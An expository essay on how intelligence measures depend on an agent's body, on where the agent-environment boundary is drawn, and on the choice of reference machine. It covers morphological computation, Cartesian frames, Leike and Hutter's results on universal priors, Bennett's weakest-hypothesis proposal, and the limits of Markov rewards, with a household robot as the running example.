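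Suppose the household robot's gripper is equally likely to be open or closed, and the controller chooses *open* or *close* with equal probability. If the gripper has jammed, it stays as it is. Knowing the signal then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and also knowing the present state leaves none, so the world measure is 1. If the gripper always follows the signal, the signal alone determines the next state and the measure is 0.

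A stiff gripper, for which a signal to change state works only half the time, gives a value in between. After the signal *close*, the gripper will certainly be closed if it was already closed, and has an even chance of being closed if it was open. The overall probability that it is closed is therefore 0.75, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. If the present state is also known, the uncertainty is zero in half of the cases and 1 bit in the other half, an average of 0.5 bits. The world measure is therefore 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

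Zahedi and Ay's second measure, the action measure, is 1 minus the information that the signal gives about the next state once the present state is known, or 1 − I(W′; A | W). The two measures agree for the jammed gripper and the one that follows its signal, but they differ in most other cases.

| Gripper | How the controller chooses its signal | World measure | Action measure |
|---|---|---|---|
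| Jammed | Coin toss | 1 | 1 |
| Obedient | Coin toss | 0 | 0 |
| Stiff | Coin toss | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Opens and closes at random | Coin toss | 0 | 1 |
| Jammed | Matches the present state | 0 | 1 |
| Obedient | Matches the present state | 0 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the controller sends *open* whenever the gripper is open and *close* whenever it is closed, so neither gripper ever moves. One can't move, and the other is following the controller's signals. Recordings of the two would be identical, so you couldn't calculate from them how much the body contributed. An experimenter would have to send the opposite signal and see what happened.

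Zahedi and Ay found a similar disagreement in a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep turning at about one revolution per second. They used versions of the measures based on sensor readings instead of world states. When the controller acted only on large errors, it stopped pushing after about two seconds and inertia kept the pendulum turning. The action measure was close to 1 and the world measure was about 0.54, its highest value in the experiment. When the controller adjusted the speed at every step and had exact readings, the world measure fell to nearly 0, but the action measure stayed near 1.

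Zahedi and Ay also discuss a vehicle imagined by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, with two light sensors connected crosswise to two motors. It steers towards or away from light, depending on the connections. The world measure gives 0 and the action measure gives 1. Zahedi and Ay conclude that the right value depends on whether the wires count as the policy or as part of the body.

In *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015) tried to improve the world measure by splitting it into two parts. One is unique information, which only the present state provides about the next state, and the other is synergy, which is available only from the state and signal together. Suppose the robot's signals are *switch*, which opens a closed gripper and closes an open one, and *leave*. If the controller picks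 a signal by tossing a coin, neither the present state nor the signal alone gives any information about the next state, but together they determine it. The world measure is then 1 bit, all of it synergy. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh therefore propose counting only the unique information, which is 0 bits here and 1 bit for the jammed gripper with random signals.

Under their definition, the stiff gripper's present state and the signal together provide 0.5 bits about its next state. Of these, 0.189 bits are available from either one, and 0.311 are synergy. Neither the body nor the controller has a unique share, even though both clearly affect what happens.

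Another approach compares the complexity of the behaviour with that of the controller. *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (2015) measures the behaviour's complexity by how much information the present state gives about the next, and the controller's by how much information the sensor readings give about its signals. Subtracting the controller's complexity from the behaviour's underestimates the body's contribution when the controller reacts to everything it observes but its signals have no effect. For a jammed gripper whose controller sends signals that match its state, the result is 1 − 1 = 0, although the body determines everything that happens.

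None of these measures accounts for whether the body's contribution is useful. The jammed gripper can get the highest possible score for morphological computation even though it can't pick up a cup.

### How much a body can simplify control

In *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014) study how complicated a controller has to be for a particular body. They start from the fact that different policies can produce exactly the same movements. Suppose a robot's gripper locks once it has closed. A policy that reacts only to the gripper's present state consists of two probabilities, the chance of sending *close* when the gripper is open and the chance of sending it when the gripper is closed. The second has no effect on the gripper's movement, so a controller needs to get only the first right.

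Montúfar and colleagues call the number of independent quantities that affect behaviour the embodied behaviour dimension, d. With |S| sensor readings and |A| possible actions, a policy of this kind has |S| × (|A| − 1) adjustable numbers. The gripper's policy has 2 × 1 = 2 of these, but d is 1 if the gripper locks and 0 if it has jammed. Poor sensors can also reduce d. If the gripper obeys but its sensor reports *open* or *closed* at random, only the average of the two probabilities affects behaviour.

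They prove that every behaviour a body allows can be produced by a policy that uses few actions. The number of actions the policy might choose after each reading, summed over all readings, need not exceed |S| + d. For the locking gripper this limit is 2 + 1 = 3, with two possible signals when it is open and one when it is closed. It follows that a controller built from one type of neural network never needs more than |S| + d − 1 hidden units, the units between the inputs and outputs. Here |S| needs to include only the readings that actually occur.

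Montúfar and colleagues tested this on a simulated six-legged robot with 12 joints. They divided each joint's readings and commands into 16 levels, which gives 16^12, or about 2.8 × 10^14, possible sensor readings and as many actions. A general theorem that doesn't take the body into account guarantees that about 4 × 10^28 hidden units are enough to represent any policy. For one walking gait, they counted 63 common readings and estimated d as 3, so 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 units should be enough. They trained 100 networks of each size from 1 to 100 units. With around 65 units, the best networks moved the robot nearly as far as the original gait, which covered 20.6 metres in 30 seconds.

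This doesn't mean the body saved 10^28 units, because the larger number covers every possible policy and the smaller one covers a single gait. Most of the reduction comes from needing only 63 readings, which depends on the task as well as the body. The researchers also estimated d from recordings of that gait, and those recordings may have included few alternatives to each command. But the theory explains how a body can make a task less difficult in Hernández-Orallo's sense. If many policies produce the same movement, a designer can choose the shortest or fastest.

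### People who depend on their surroundings

People rely on technology and each other as well as on their bodies. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describe a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get food, clothes or even the materials for composing. They call such a person a "Fragile Genius", and add that most people are fragile geniuses too, because without modern technology and other people's specialised work they would struggle to find food, build a shelter or treat an injury.

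Crosby and Shevlin were responding to the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. The composer adapts badly but still seems intelligent. They make the opposite point with bees, which rarely lack what they need to navigate because they can use landmarks, the sun, polarised light and a record of their own movements. Crosby and Shevlin suggest that a definition should give some weight to how difficult an agent's achievements are, not just to how it copes with shortages.

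A cooperative setting helps the composer in two ways that are easy to confuse. It provides meals and paper now, and it earlier enabled the composer to learn music. Moving the composer to a desert island would remove the meals and paper but leave the musical knowledge. Someone who had grown up on the island would have learned a different policy. Holding current surroundings constant therefore doesn't remove the influence of earlier ones. Similarly, giving two robots the same legs doesn't show what they learned from having different bodies before.

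### Holding the body fixed or averaging over bodies

The simplest way to compare two controllers is to run them on the same body. Any consistent difference in success must then come from the controllers, including their hardware and what they have already learned. But the size of the difference may depend on the body. Suppose a simple controller succeeds 0% of the time with badly designed legs and 30% with good ones, while a better controller succeeds 20% and 90% of the time. The better controller adds 20 percentage points on one body and 60 on the other, so no fixed amount of success can be credited to the controller. On some bodies, the difference may not show up at all. The MIT robot could walk on a ramp with a controller that did nothing, so being able to walk there wouldn't show that one controller was better than another.

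Averaging a controller's performance over many bodies avoids relying on one body that happens to suit it. The Legg–Hutter formula does this in effect, because its environments include different bodies. But someone has to decide how much weight each body gets. Suppose controller A succeeds 90% of the time on legs and 30% on wheels, while controller B succeeds 60% and 50% of the time. A has the higher average if wheels get less than 60% of the weight, and B does if they get more.

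The evidence supports a limited separation of intelligence from the body. The MIT robot had the same legs before and after training, but it could walk on level ground only after training. One can compare controllers on a given body or across a stated range of bodies, but can't give a controller a single score that is independent of that choice.

A better test of level 3 would change the body partway through. An examiner could disable a wheel or cover a camera and measure how quickly the robot recovers. For a fair comparison, the examiner would have to give the robots identical bodies and similar experience beforehand, and check that none already had a routine for that fault.

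## How the boundary and the reference machine change the score

Comparing two controllers on the same body makes sense only if people agree where the controller stops and the body begins. The Legg–Hutter score also depends on the choice of reference machine, the computer used to measure the length of each environment's program. Both choices come before scoring, and either can change which agent ranks higher.

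### Where to draw the boundary

For the first choice, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook gives the general rule that anything the agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A person's muscles and skeleton are therefore part of the environment, and so is reward, even though the body presumably computes it internally. Knowing how something works doesn't make it part of the agent. The household robot's program may contain an exact model of the gripper, but the gripper is still part of the environment because the program can't make it close when it's jammed.

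This rule doesn't pick out a single boundary, because what the agent can change depends on what counts as the agent. If a program sends *grasp* to a fixed translator, the translator is part of the environment because the program can't change it. If the robot's learning process can rewrite the translator, there is a good case for calling the translator part of the agent. Read strictly, the rule would even exclude most of a learning program from the agent, because the program can't set its own memory to arbitrary values. The same chapter allows actions that only control what the agent thinks about, which puts the boundary somewhere inside what most people would call the mind.

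The boundary may also move over time. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. For example, a robot new to a kitchen can only observe whether the light is on. Once it has learned to use the switch, it can turn the light on or off.

### Values that change with the boundary

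In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) worked out which quantities in reinforcement learning depend on where the boundary is drawn. Programs that learn video games often shrink each screen image before a neural network estimates the value of each action. The program behaves identically whether the shrinking counts as part of the agent or part of the environment. But the optimal value of an action may differ. This is the reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, and an agent that sees the full image may be able to do better than one that sees only the small one.

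Suppose the household robot has to put the cup away and can go down either of two corridors. Each ends at a pair of cupboards, one of which is locked. The left cupboard is unlocked 90% of the time in the first corridor and 50% of the time in the second. The full camera image shows which cupboard is unlocked, but the shrunken image doesn't.

| What the agent sees | Best expected reward, first corridor | Best expected reward, second corridor |
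|---|---|---|
| Full image | 1 | 1 |
| Shrunken image | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Both corridors are equally good if the robot sees the full image, but if it sees only the shrunken image, it should always take the first corridor and try the left cupboard. Jiang uses an example with this structure to show that imitating an optimal policy can be useless. An expert that sees the full image has no reason to prefer the first corridor, so a robot that sees less learns nothing from copying the expert's route.

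In the extreme case, the choice of boundary can remove chance. A simulated coin toss comes from a random number generator. If the boundary is drawn so that the agent observes the generator's internal state, the best possible agent predicts every toss, while no agent without that information can expect to get more than half right. Some planning programs come close to having this information because they save and restore a simulator's entire memory, including the generator's state. A network that learns to copy their moves may be copying choices based on information it will never have.

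The boundary can also change what a theorem guarantees about a learning program. Jiang's smallest example has only one action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in another, and the two situations are equally common. The learner can't tell them apart and predicts 0.5 in both. It earns 0.5 on average wherever the boundary is drawn. If the boundary hides the difference between the situations, the prediction is exactly right and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the boundary reveals the difference, the average squared error is 0.25 and the theorem guarantees only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is uninformative because no reward is below 0. Jiang proves that a standard algorithm, Fitted Q-Iteration, can have guarantees that are the same at every boundary, but doesn't suggest giving up the ordinary kind, which is easier to work with.

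Moving the boundary doesn't change the total reward that a fixed policy can expect from the start, which is the value V in the Legg–Hutter formula, but it can change the weight that multiplies V. Suppose the bare environment has a complexity of 3 bits and the environment with the translator has 8. A robot with a V of 0.72 adds 0.09 to its score if the translator counts as part of the agent, but only about 0.003 if it counts as part of the environment. Strictly speaking, the formula is scoring two different policies, g∘π and π, each with its own sum, so anyone scoring a physical robot has to decide which of the two the robot is.

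### Detailed environments and bare agents

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the field has paid too little attention to the agent's side of the boundary. The field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, which lists the possible states and actions and gives rules for what follows each action and how much reward it earns. It has no standard model of an agent. Q-learning, for example, describes only one way an agent could work. They call this imbalance the "environment spotlight", and they want a general model of agents that would help researchers study bodies, limited resources and the boundary itself.

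The Legg–Hutter definition fits this description because it sets detailed conditions for environments but lets an agent be any rule for choosing actions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan mainly want to balance this way of treating agents, not reject it. Their criticism explains why the formula can't help anyone find the boundary. The formula describes an agent only by the symbols that cross the boundary, so someone has to draw the boundary first.

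The other two dogmas concern learning and goals. Researchers tend to treat learning as a search for a solution, which can stop once the solution is found. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would like more work on agents that never stop adapting. Researchers also tend to assume that maximising reward can express any goal, but it can express only preferences that meet five conditions. One condition is that any two outcomes must be comparable, even a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same restriction because it expresses all success as reward.

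### Whether a thermostat is an agent

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. It makes the broader claim that nobody can measure agency without first choosing a reference frame, a set of commitments about what to count. The argument starts from an earlier definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which the paper divides into four properties.

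The first is individuality, meaning that a boundary separates the system from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The stick may be best understood as part of the person or as an object in the world, depending on what the person is doing. Likewise, the boundary of a thermostat could include the heater it controls or only the switch.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Zachary Kenton and colleagues have a method for finding agents in a causal model, but the result depends on which variables the model contains. The method may find an agent with one reasonable set of variables and none with another.

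The third property is having a goal, which is hard to test because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Observing behaviour alone can't show whether a system has a goal, because every behaviour is optimal if all rewards are zero. To rule out such empty goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple goals.

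Finally, an agent has to adapt. A policy that chooses each action according to the latest observation adapts in the sense that its actions vary with what it observes. But it always does the same thing after the same observation, so someone looking for learning would call it fixed.

The examples make a good case that these judgements need assumptions. They don't show that all assumptions are equally good, although Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of assumptions arbitrary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as an agent when doing so is useful. Someone who thinks of a working thermostat as trying to keep a room at 20 degrees can predict that it will turn on the heater when a window opens. Thinking of a rock as trying to roll downhill adds nothing to a physical description. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose a frame but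 leave the question open. They also haven't defined frames mathematically or formally proved their claim.

Even a full proof wouldn't settle how intelligence scores depend on the frame, because the relationship between intelligence and agency is not yet well understood, according to Abel and colleagues. In physics, two observers who measure different speeds for the same train can convert one measurement into the other. The equality between V(π, μ with g) and V(g∘π, μ) is a conversion rule of this kind for reward, but no one has a similar rule for the other three properties.

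### One small world, divided in two ways

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) provides a way to write the boundary down explicitly. It starts with a set W of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that maps each pair of options to the resulting world. A small frame can be written as a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns.

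Garrabrant's example has four worlds, which differ in whether it rains and whether someone has an umbrella. The obvious division makes the person the agent and the weather the environment:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Leave umbrella | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |

The same four worlds also fit a frame in which the person and the weather together form one agent:

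| | The environment's only option |
|---|---|
| Take umbrella and rain | Umbrella, rain |
| Take umbrella and shine | Umbrella, sun |
| Leave umbrella and rain | No umbrella, rain |
| Leave umbrella and shine | No umbrella, sun |

An agent's table determines what it can control and observe. The agent controls a fact if the table has one row where the fact is true in every column and another where it is false in every column. In the first table, the agent controls whether the person has an umbrella but not whether it rains, while in the second table the agent controls both.

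An agent observes a fact if it can make any choice depend on that fact. In the table, this means that for every two rows, there must be a row that gives the same results as one of them when the fact is true and as the other when it is false. The agent in the first table can't observe rain, because it has no row for taking the umbrella only if it rains. If the person can look out of the window first, the table gains two rows, *take umbrella only in rain* and *take umbrella only in sun*. The agent can then observe rain, and it also controls whether the umbrella matches the weather.

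If the environment has at least one option, no agent can both control and observe the same fact. Such an agent would need an option that makes the fact false if it is true and true if it is false, and no world can result from that. The all-powerful agent in the second table therefore observes nothing of interest. Swapping that table's rows and columns gives the opposite case, which the post *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes as a powerless bystander. It has one option, controls nothing and observes everything. This use of "observe" is odd, but it follows from defining an observation as something the agent can act on.

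Frames also allow comparisons between agents with different lists of actions. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) describe a driver who values a seaside route at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and a highway at 5 in any weather. The driver then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. Each of the two original roads matches one of the three roads now available in every kind of weather, so the driver with three roads is at least as powerful as the driver with two. The reverse isn't true, because neither original road is ever worth 6.

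In this sense, a household robot that controls its torques is at least as powerful as one that can only send commands such as *grasp*, though the comparison does not account for how hard it is to find the right torques.

The formalism also partly explains how torques can be grouped into actions. If the worlds record only where the cup ends up, many different torque sequences will have identical rows, which Garrabrant and colleagues treat as the same act. But someone still has to decide that the cup's position is what matters. A Cartesian frame also starts with a given set of options that the agent can choose from freely. It makes the consequences of a boundary clear, but it doesn't show where the boundary should go or whether a model needs one.

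### Reference machines that favour a chosen policy

Once the boundary is settled, the Legg–Hutter score still requires a choice of reference machine. Kitchens that provide *grasp* have short programs and large weights on a machine with *grasp* as a built-in instruction, but may need much longer programs on a machine without it.

Changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking. In the toy example with two environments, agent A scored about 0.116 and agent B about 0.081. Suppose another machine needs 5 bits for the first environment and 3 for the second, instead of the other way round. A's score falls to about 0.041 and B's rises to about 0.138, although both agents behave as before.

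In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that for any computable policy, a suitable choice of reference machine brings its score as close as one likes to the highest possible. A policy of doing nothing can therefore be rated almost as intelligent as AIXI. On another machine, the original AIXI scores almost 0 while the best agents score almost 1. These results use a variant of Legg and Hutter's formula that discounts later rewards and admits slightly more environments.

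The second result is easier to prove. Whatever action AIXI takes first, there is a simple environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if an agent starts with that action and 1 forever if it starts with any other. A reference machine can have such a short program for this environment that the environment gets 99% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The same construction works against every deterministic policy.

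The first result uses what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as always staying on the charger, there is an environment that behaves exactly like ξ, the ordinary mixture of all computable environments, as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets a reward of 0 forever.

A reference machine can make the punishing environment 100 times as likely as the ordinary mixture. AIXI then expects to get nothing with probability 100/101 if it departs from the charger policy, so its expected reward for doing so is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. It will therefore stay on the charger as long as it expects an average reward of more than 0.01 there. Experience can't change these probabilities while AIXI follows the policy, because the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations. AIXI has the highest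 score on its own machine, and on this machine it behaves almost exactly like the charger policy, so the charger policy's score must be almost as high.

A different reference machine can give all policies the same score. Suppose an agent has two actions and will live for m steps. The machine reads m extra random bits at the start of each program and uses one at each step to decide whether to swap the two actions. Since each bit is as likely to swap them as not, the agent's choice doesn't affect its expected reward. The agent can't learn the pattern either, because the bit for one step gives no information about the next. This complicates the defence that the Legg–Hutter sum includes environments with awkward interfaces. An agent can benefit from learning what its actions do if the swap is fixed, but not if it is redrawn at random at every step, and the reference machine determines how much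 weight each kind of environment gets.

AIXI was also considered optimal because no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that the same is true of every policy, because for any policy and any rival, some environment gives the policy more reward than the rival when their actions first differ.

### An interpreter between mind and world

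Michael Timothy Bennett sees these results as a sign of a deeper mistake. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022), f₁ is an agent's mind, f₂ is the interpreter that runs it, and f₃ is the reality, including the agent's body, in which the agent pursues its goals. The outcome is f₃(f₂(f₁)). The mind affects reality only through the interpreter, so claims about how well f₁ performs by itself are subjective. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) calls this picture "computational dualism", after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances, with software in place of the mind and hardware in place of the body.

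Bennett would replace it with f₂(f₃(f₁)). The interpreter, f₂, is now something like the laws of nature, which run all of reality, f₃, and the mind, f₁, is one part of that reality. Someone who does a sum with pen and paper is thinking partly with the paper, so there is no need to say where the mind ends and the tools begin.

The argument works well for ordinary software, since the same program may control a robot well on a fast processor and badly on a slow one. It fits Leike and Hutter's results less well, because the reference machine doesn't run AIXI, which is incomputable. The machine determines the probability AIXI initially assigns to each environment, so changing it produces an agent with different beliefs, not the same agent on different hardware. Bennett does describe the notation as informal.

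A less drastic way to deal with hardware is to keep it separate from software but score the two together. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1990s paper by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, does this by giving a value V(l, M, E) to a program l running on a machine M in an environment E. This deals with the slow processor, but a designer who cares about several environments still has to choose a probability for each. In the Legg–Hutter formula, the choice of reference machine determines how much each environment counts.

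### Preferring the hypothesis that rules out least

Bennett also wants to replace the preference for short programs. The proposal starts with a finite vocabulary of facts that a system can register or bring about, such as the signals in its sensors and motors. A statement is a set of these facts that can all be true at once. A task specifies some situations and the correct ways to complete them. A hypothesis is adequate if, in those situations, it allows all the correct completions and no others. When several hypotheses are adequate, Bennett's agent chooses the "weakest", the one compatible with the most statements.

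One of Bennett's examples has six possible states of the world and two hypotheses that give the right answers in every situation seen so far. The first requires a single fact, z, which is true in two states, and the second requires two facts, j and k, which are true together in four. The first hypothesis is shorter, but Bennett's rule selects the second because it excludes fewer states and so is more likely to remain right when the task turns out to be larger.

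Let a be the number of possible decisions outside the known situations, and b the number of these that a hypothesis allows. If every task is equally likely, Bennett's proof gives the probability that the hypothesis extends to the larger task as 2^b/2^a. With ten such decisions, a hypothesis that allows six has a probability of 1/16, and one that allows three has a probability of 1/128. A finite vocabulary makes the weakest hypothesis computable, unlike the shortest program, although finding it can take a lot of computation.

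Bennett tested the idea on binary arithmetic. Each 8-bit string contained four bits of input and four of output, which makes 16 strings for addition and 16 for multiplication. A program received some of the 16 strings, found the weakest and the shortest adequate hypotheses, and used each one to fill in a missing bit in all 16. A hypothesis succeeded only if it produced exactly the right set of strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

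| Operation | Examples seen | Success with weakest hypothesis | Success with shortest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

With 14 examples, the difference is far larger than the margins of error, which are about 10 percentage points for addition and 5 or 6 for multiplication. With six examples of addition, there is no clear difference. Bennett (2023) reports that weak hypotheses generalised at 110% to 500% of the rate of simple ones. This range matches the ratios in the table, and the 500% comes from comparing 5% with 1%.

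Bennett also reports what share of the correct strings each hypothesis recovered. For addition with 14 examples, the averages were 98% and 91%. This measure ignores any wrong strings a hypothesis allows, so it favours less restrictive hypotheses. The success rates in the table don't have this bias.

The experiment is good evidence that choosing the shortest hypothesis isn't always best. It is weaker evidence about AIXI, because "shortest" here means having the fewest facts from Bennett's vocabulary, not having the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett explains that the framework doesn't allow a direct comparison between the two measures.

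The proposal also probably does not remove subjectivity, because the result depends on the vocabulary. Suppose the household robot has learned that a large red cup is the right one to bring, and it is choosing between the hypotheses *red* and *large*. If its vocabulary has two colours and three sizes, *red* is compatible with four statements (*red* alone, or with any of the three sizes) and *large* with three, so *red* is weaker. If the vocabulary has five colours instead and the cups stay the same, *red* is still compatible with four statements but *large* is compatible with six, so *large* is weaker.

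Bennett can reply that the vocabulary isn't a free choice, because it consists of the circuits a particular machine has. That is a reasonable answer for one machine, but it makes the weakest hypothesis depend on the machine's sensors, so two robots with different cameras may learn different things from the same cup. The proof also needs every task in the vocabulary to be equally likely. Bennett argues that any other distribution would mean the environment favors some goals, but what counts as equally likely depends on how the vocabulary divides up the tasks.

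### Conventions, long experience and natural machines

Changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent under the Legg–Hutter definition. Defenders of the definition can reply that every measurement needs some convention, and that nobody calls temperature subjective because it has several scales. That is a fair answer to an objection to conventions in general, but not to this one, because changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two cups of tea is hotter. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

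Another defence is that the choice of machine matters less as experience accumulates. Any universal computer can run another's programs if it is first given a compiler that translates them. Changing machines therefore changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. For an agent that only predicts a sequence, this also limits the number of extra mistakes to a constant, and a hundred extra mistakes hardly matter over a million predictions.

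The defence is much weaker for agents that act, because what they observe depends on what they do. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but not necessarily of actions it never tries. Leike and Hutter describe a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. With a dogmatic prior for this policy, AIXI gets only a third of the bits right forever, although it could get half of them right by guessing. However, AIXI does learn to predict if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment then has no effect. Agents like AIXI also eventually do well in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, if they look far enough ahead.

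Adding exploration also helps. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp approaches the best possible average performance on any reference machine, but it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because even the best policy gets very little reward from inside the trap.

The weights in the sum stay fixed however long the agents live, so experience does not reduce the score's dependence on the reference machine. If program lengths on two reference machines differ by up to 10 bits, the weight of an environment can differ by a factor of up to 1,024.

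The remaining hope is to agree on a natural machine. The machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs are plainly artificial. The one that makes all policies equal has no programs of m bits or fewer, and it no longer makes them equal if the agent lives longer than m steps. It is harder to say what makes a machine natural. To find out, Markus Müller supposed that machines simulate one another at random, with shorter compilers more likely, and looked for the machines that would come up most often in the long run. He found that the calculation has no stable answer.

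One could instead require a short compiler between the chosen machine and some ordinary one. The ordinary machine would have to be chosen first, and the requirement may not exclude many machines. By Leike and Hutter's estimate, a dogmatic machine with a threshold of 0.01 needs only about 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. Running the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary machine takes more bits, mainly because the compiler must also describe the favoured policy, but that description may be very short for a policy like staying on the charger.

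For a practical test, it may be enough that agents rank in the same order under several programming languages. Examiners could publish the language they used to measure complexity, then repeat the calculation with others that nobody designed with the test in mind. If one agent ranks higher with every language, the choice of language probably isn't the reason. If the order changes, the examiners should report that the comparison has no clear winner.

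## Goals whose meaning depends on the environment

Each environment in the Legg–Hutter sum has its own rewards, so the formula has no separate term for a goal that an agent could carry from one environment to another. Changing the reference machine changes the weight of each environment, but not what earns reward there.

### One rule in two buildings

In a Markov decision process, a reward function assigns a number to each step, based on the state the agent was in, its action and the state it reached. The function makes sense only for the states of that environment. Suppose the designer of a household robot writes a rule that gives a reward of 1 for reaching state 7, the charger, in a building with 20 numbered places. The designer then moves the robot to a second building, also with 20 numbered places. The rule still runs, but state 7 is now on the stairs and the charger is state 12.

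Legg and Hutter avoid this problem because their formula doesn't need to specify what a reward is for. The sum includes the first building with a reward at the charger, with a reward on the stairs, and with every other computable reward rule that keeps the total within 1. If exactly one of the 20 places earns reward, the two buildings give 40 environments. The formula has the advantage of including every pairing of a building and a reward rule, but it doesn't connect the two environments in which the charger earns reward.

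Two hypothetical robots ignore their rewards. One always goes to the charger, and the other always goes to state 7. In the first building, the stairs are state 12.

| Environment | Reward for the robot that goes to the charger | Reward for the robot that goes to state 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First building, reward at the charger | 1 | 1 |
| First building, reward on the stairs | 0 | 0 |
| Second building, reward at the charger | 1 | 0 |
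| Second building, reward on the stairs | 0 | 1 |

If the four environments have equal weights, both robots get the same score from them. An owner who wants a robot that can charge itself anywhere would strongly prefer the first.

As long as rewards keep coming, a defender of the formula can correctly reply that a good agent would beat both robots by finding out what earns reward and going there. But if the second building has no reward signal, the robot has to carry over a goal from the first building, where its experience fits *go to the charger* and *go to state 7* equally well.

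### A map from environments to utility functions

Proposals for handling this are easier to compare in a common notation. Let ν be an environment with its rewards removed. A goal can then be a map, G, that gives each ν a utility function G(ν), which assigns a number to every possible course of events in ν. (Defining those events is harder if the agent is part of the environment, as in Nate Soares's interaction problem.) The charger goal is a map that assigns utility to state 7 in the first building and state 12 in the second. The state-7 goal is a different map that gives the same utility function in the first building.

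An agent's score for a single goal would be

Υ_G(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν, G(ν)),

where w(ν) is the weight of each environment and V is the expected utility of policy π there. If G is the charger map and each building has a weight of 1/2, the robot that goes to the charger scores 1 and the robot that goes to state 7 scores 1/2.

Writing down G doesn't explain where it comes from. There are 20 × 20 = 400 maps that reward one place in each building, and most are arbitrary pairs, such as the charger in one and a broom cupboard in the other. Averaging an agent's score over all 400 gives the same result as averaging over the original 40 environments, because each pairing of a building and a rewarded place occurs in 20 of the maps. Connecting goals across environments affects the score only if someone favours some maps over others. Proposals differ in who supplies G and in whether the agent has to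 work out G(ν) for itself.

### What a reward can express in one environment

Even within one environment, some goals are hard to write as rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. Alice knows the environment's states and laws, but she can convey the task to Bob only by choosing his rewards. The rewards must be Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current step and not on anything that happened earlier. Her task can take one of three forms:

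- A set of acceptable policies, which should all be better than every other policy.
- An ordering of policies, which can also separate the merely bad from the disastrous.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice could use one to ask Bob to reach the charger within 30 steps or, failing that, to reach the right floor within 20.

For each form, Abel and colleagues found a task that no Markov reward can express. The following example has the same structure as theirs. Suppose the robot goes back and forth between the kitchen and the hall, and in each room it picks something up with its left or right arm. To even out the wear, its owner wants it to use one arm in the kitchen and the other in the hall, but doesn't mind which arm it uses in which room.

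Let k_L and k_R be the total rewards the robot collects in the kitchen if it uses its left or right arm there, and let h_L and h_R be the same totals for the hall. The acceptable policies earn k_L + h_R and k_R + h_L. The unacceptable ones, which use the same arm in both rooms, earn k_L + h_L and k_R + h_R. Both pairs have the same sum, k_L + k_R + h_L + h_R, so the two acceptable policies can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards are.

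The difficulty disappears if the state also records which arm the robot used last, because a reward of 1 for switching arms is then Markov. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) therefore describes the result as a limit on rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space. Legg–Hutter environments can base rewards on the whole history, so they can include the arm-switching task. With Markov rewards, though, the available goals depend on what the state records.

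Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds suitable rewards if there are any:

1. For each relevant policy, calculate how often it can expect to take each action in each state, counting later visits for less.
2. Treat the rewards as unknowns. A policy's value is the sum of each reward multiplied by its expected number of visits, so a requirement that one policy should beat another is a linear inequality.
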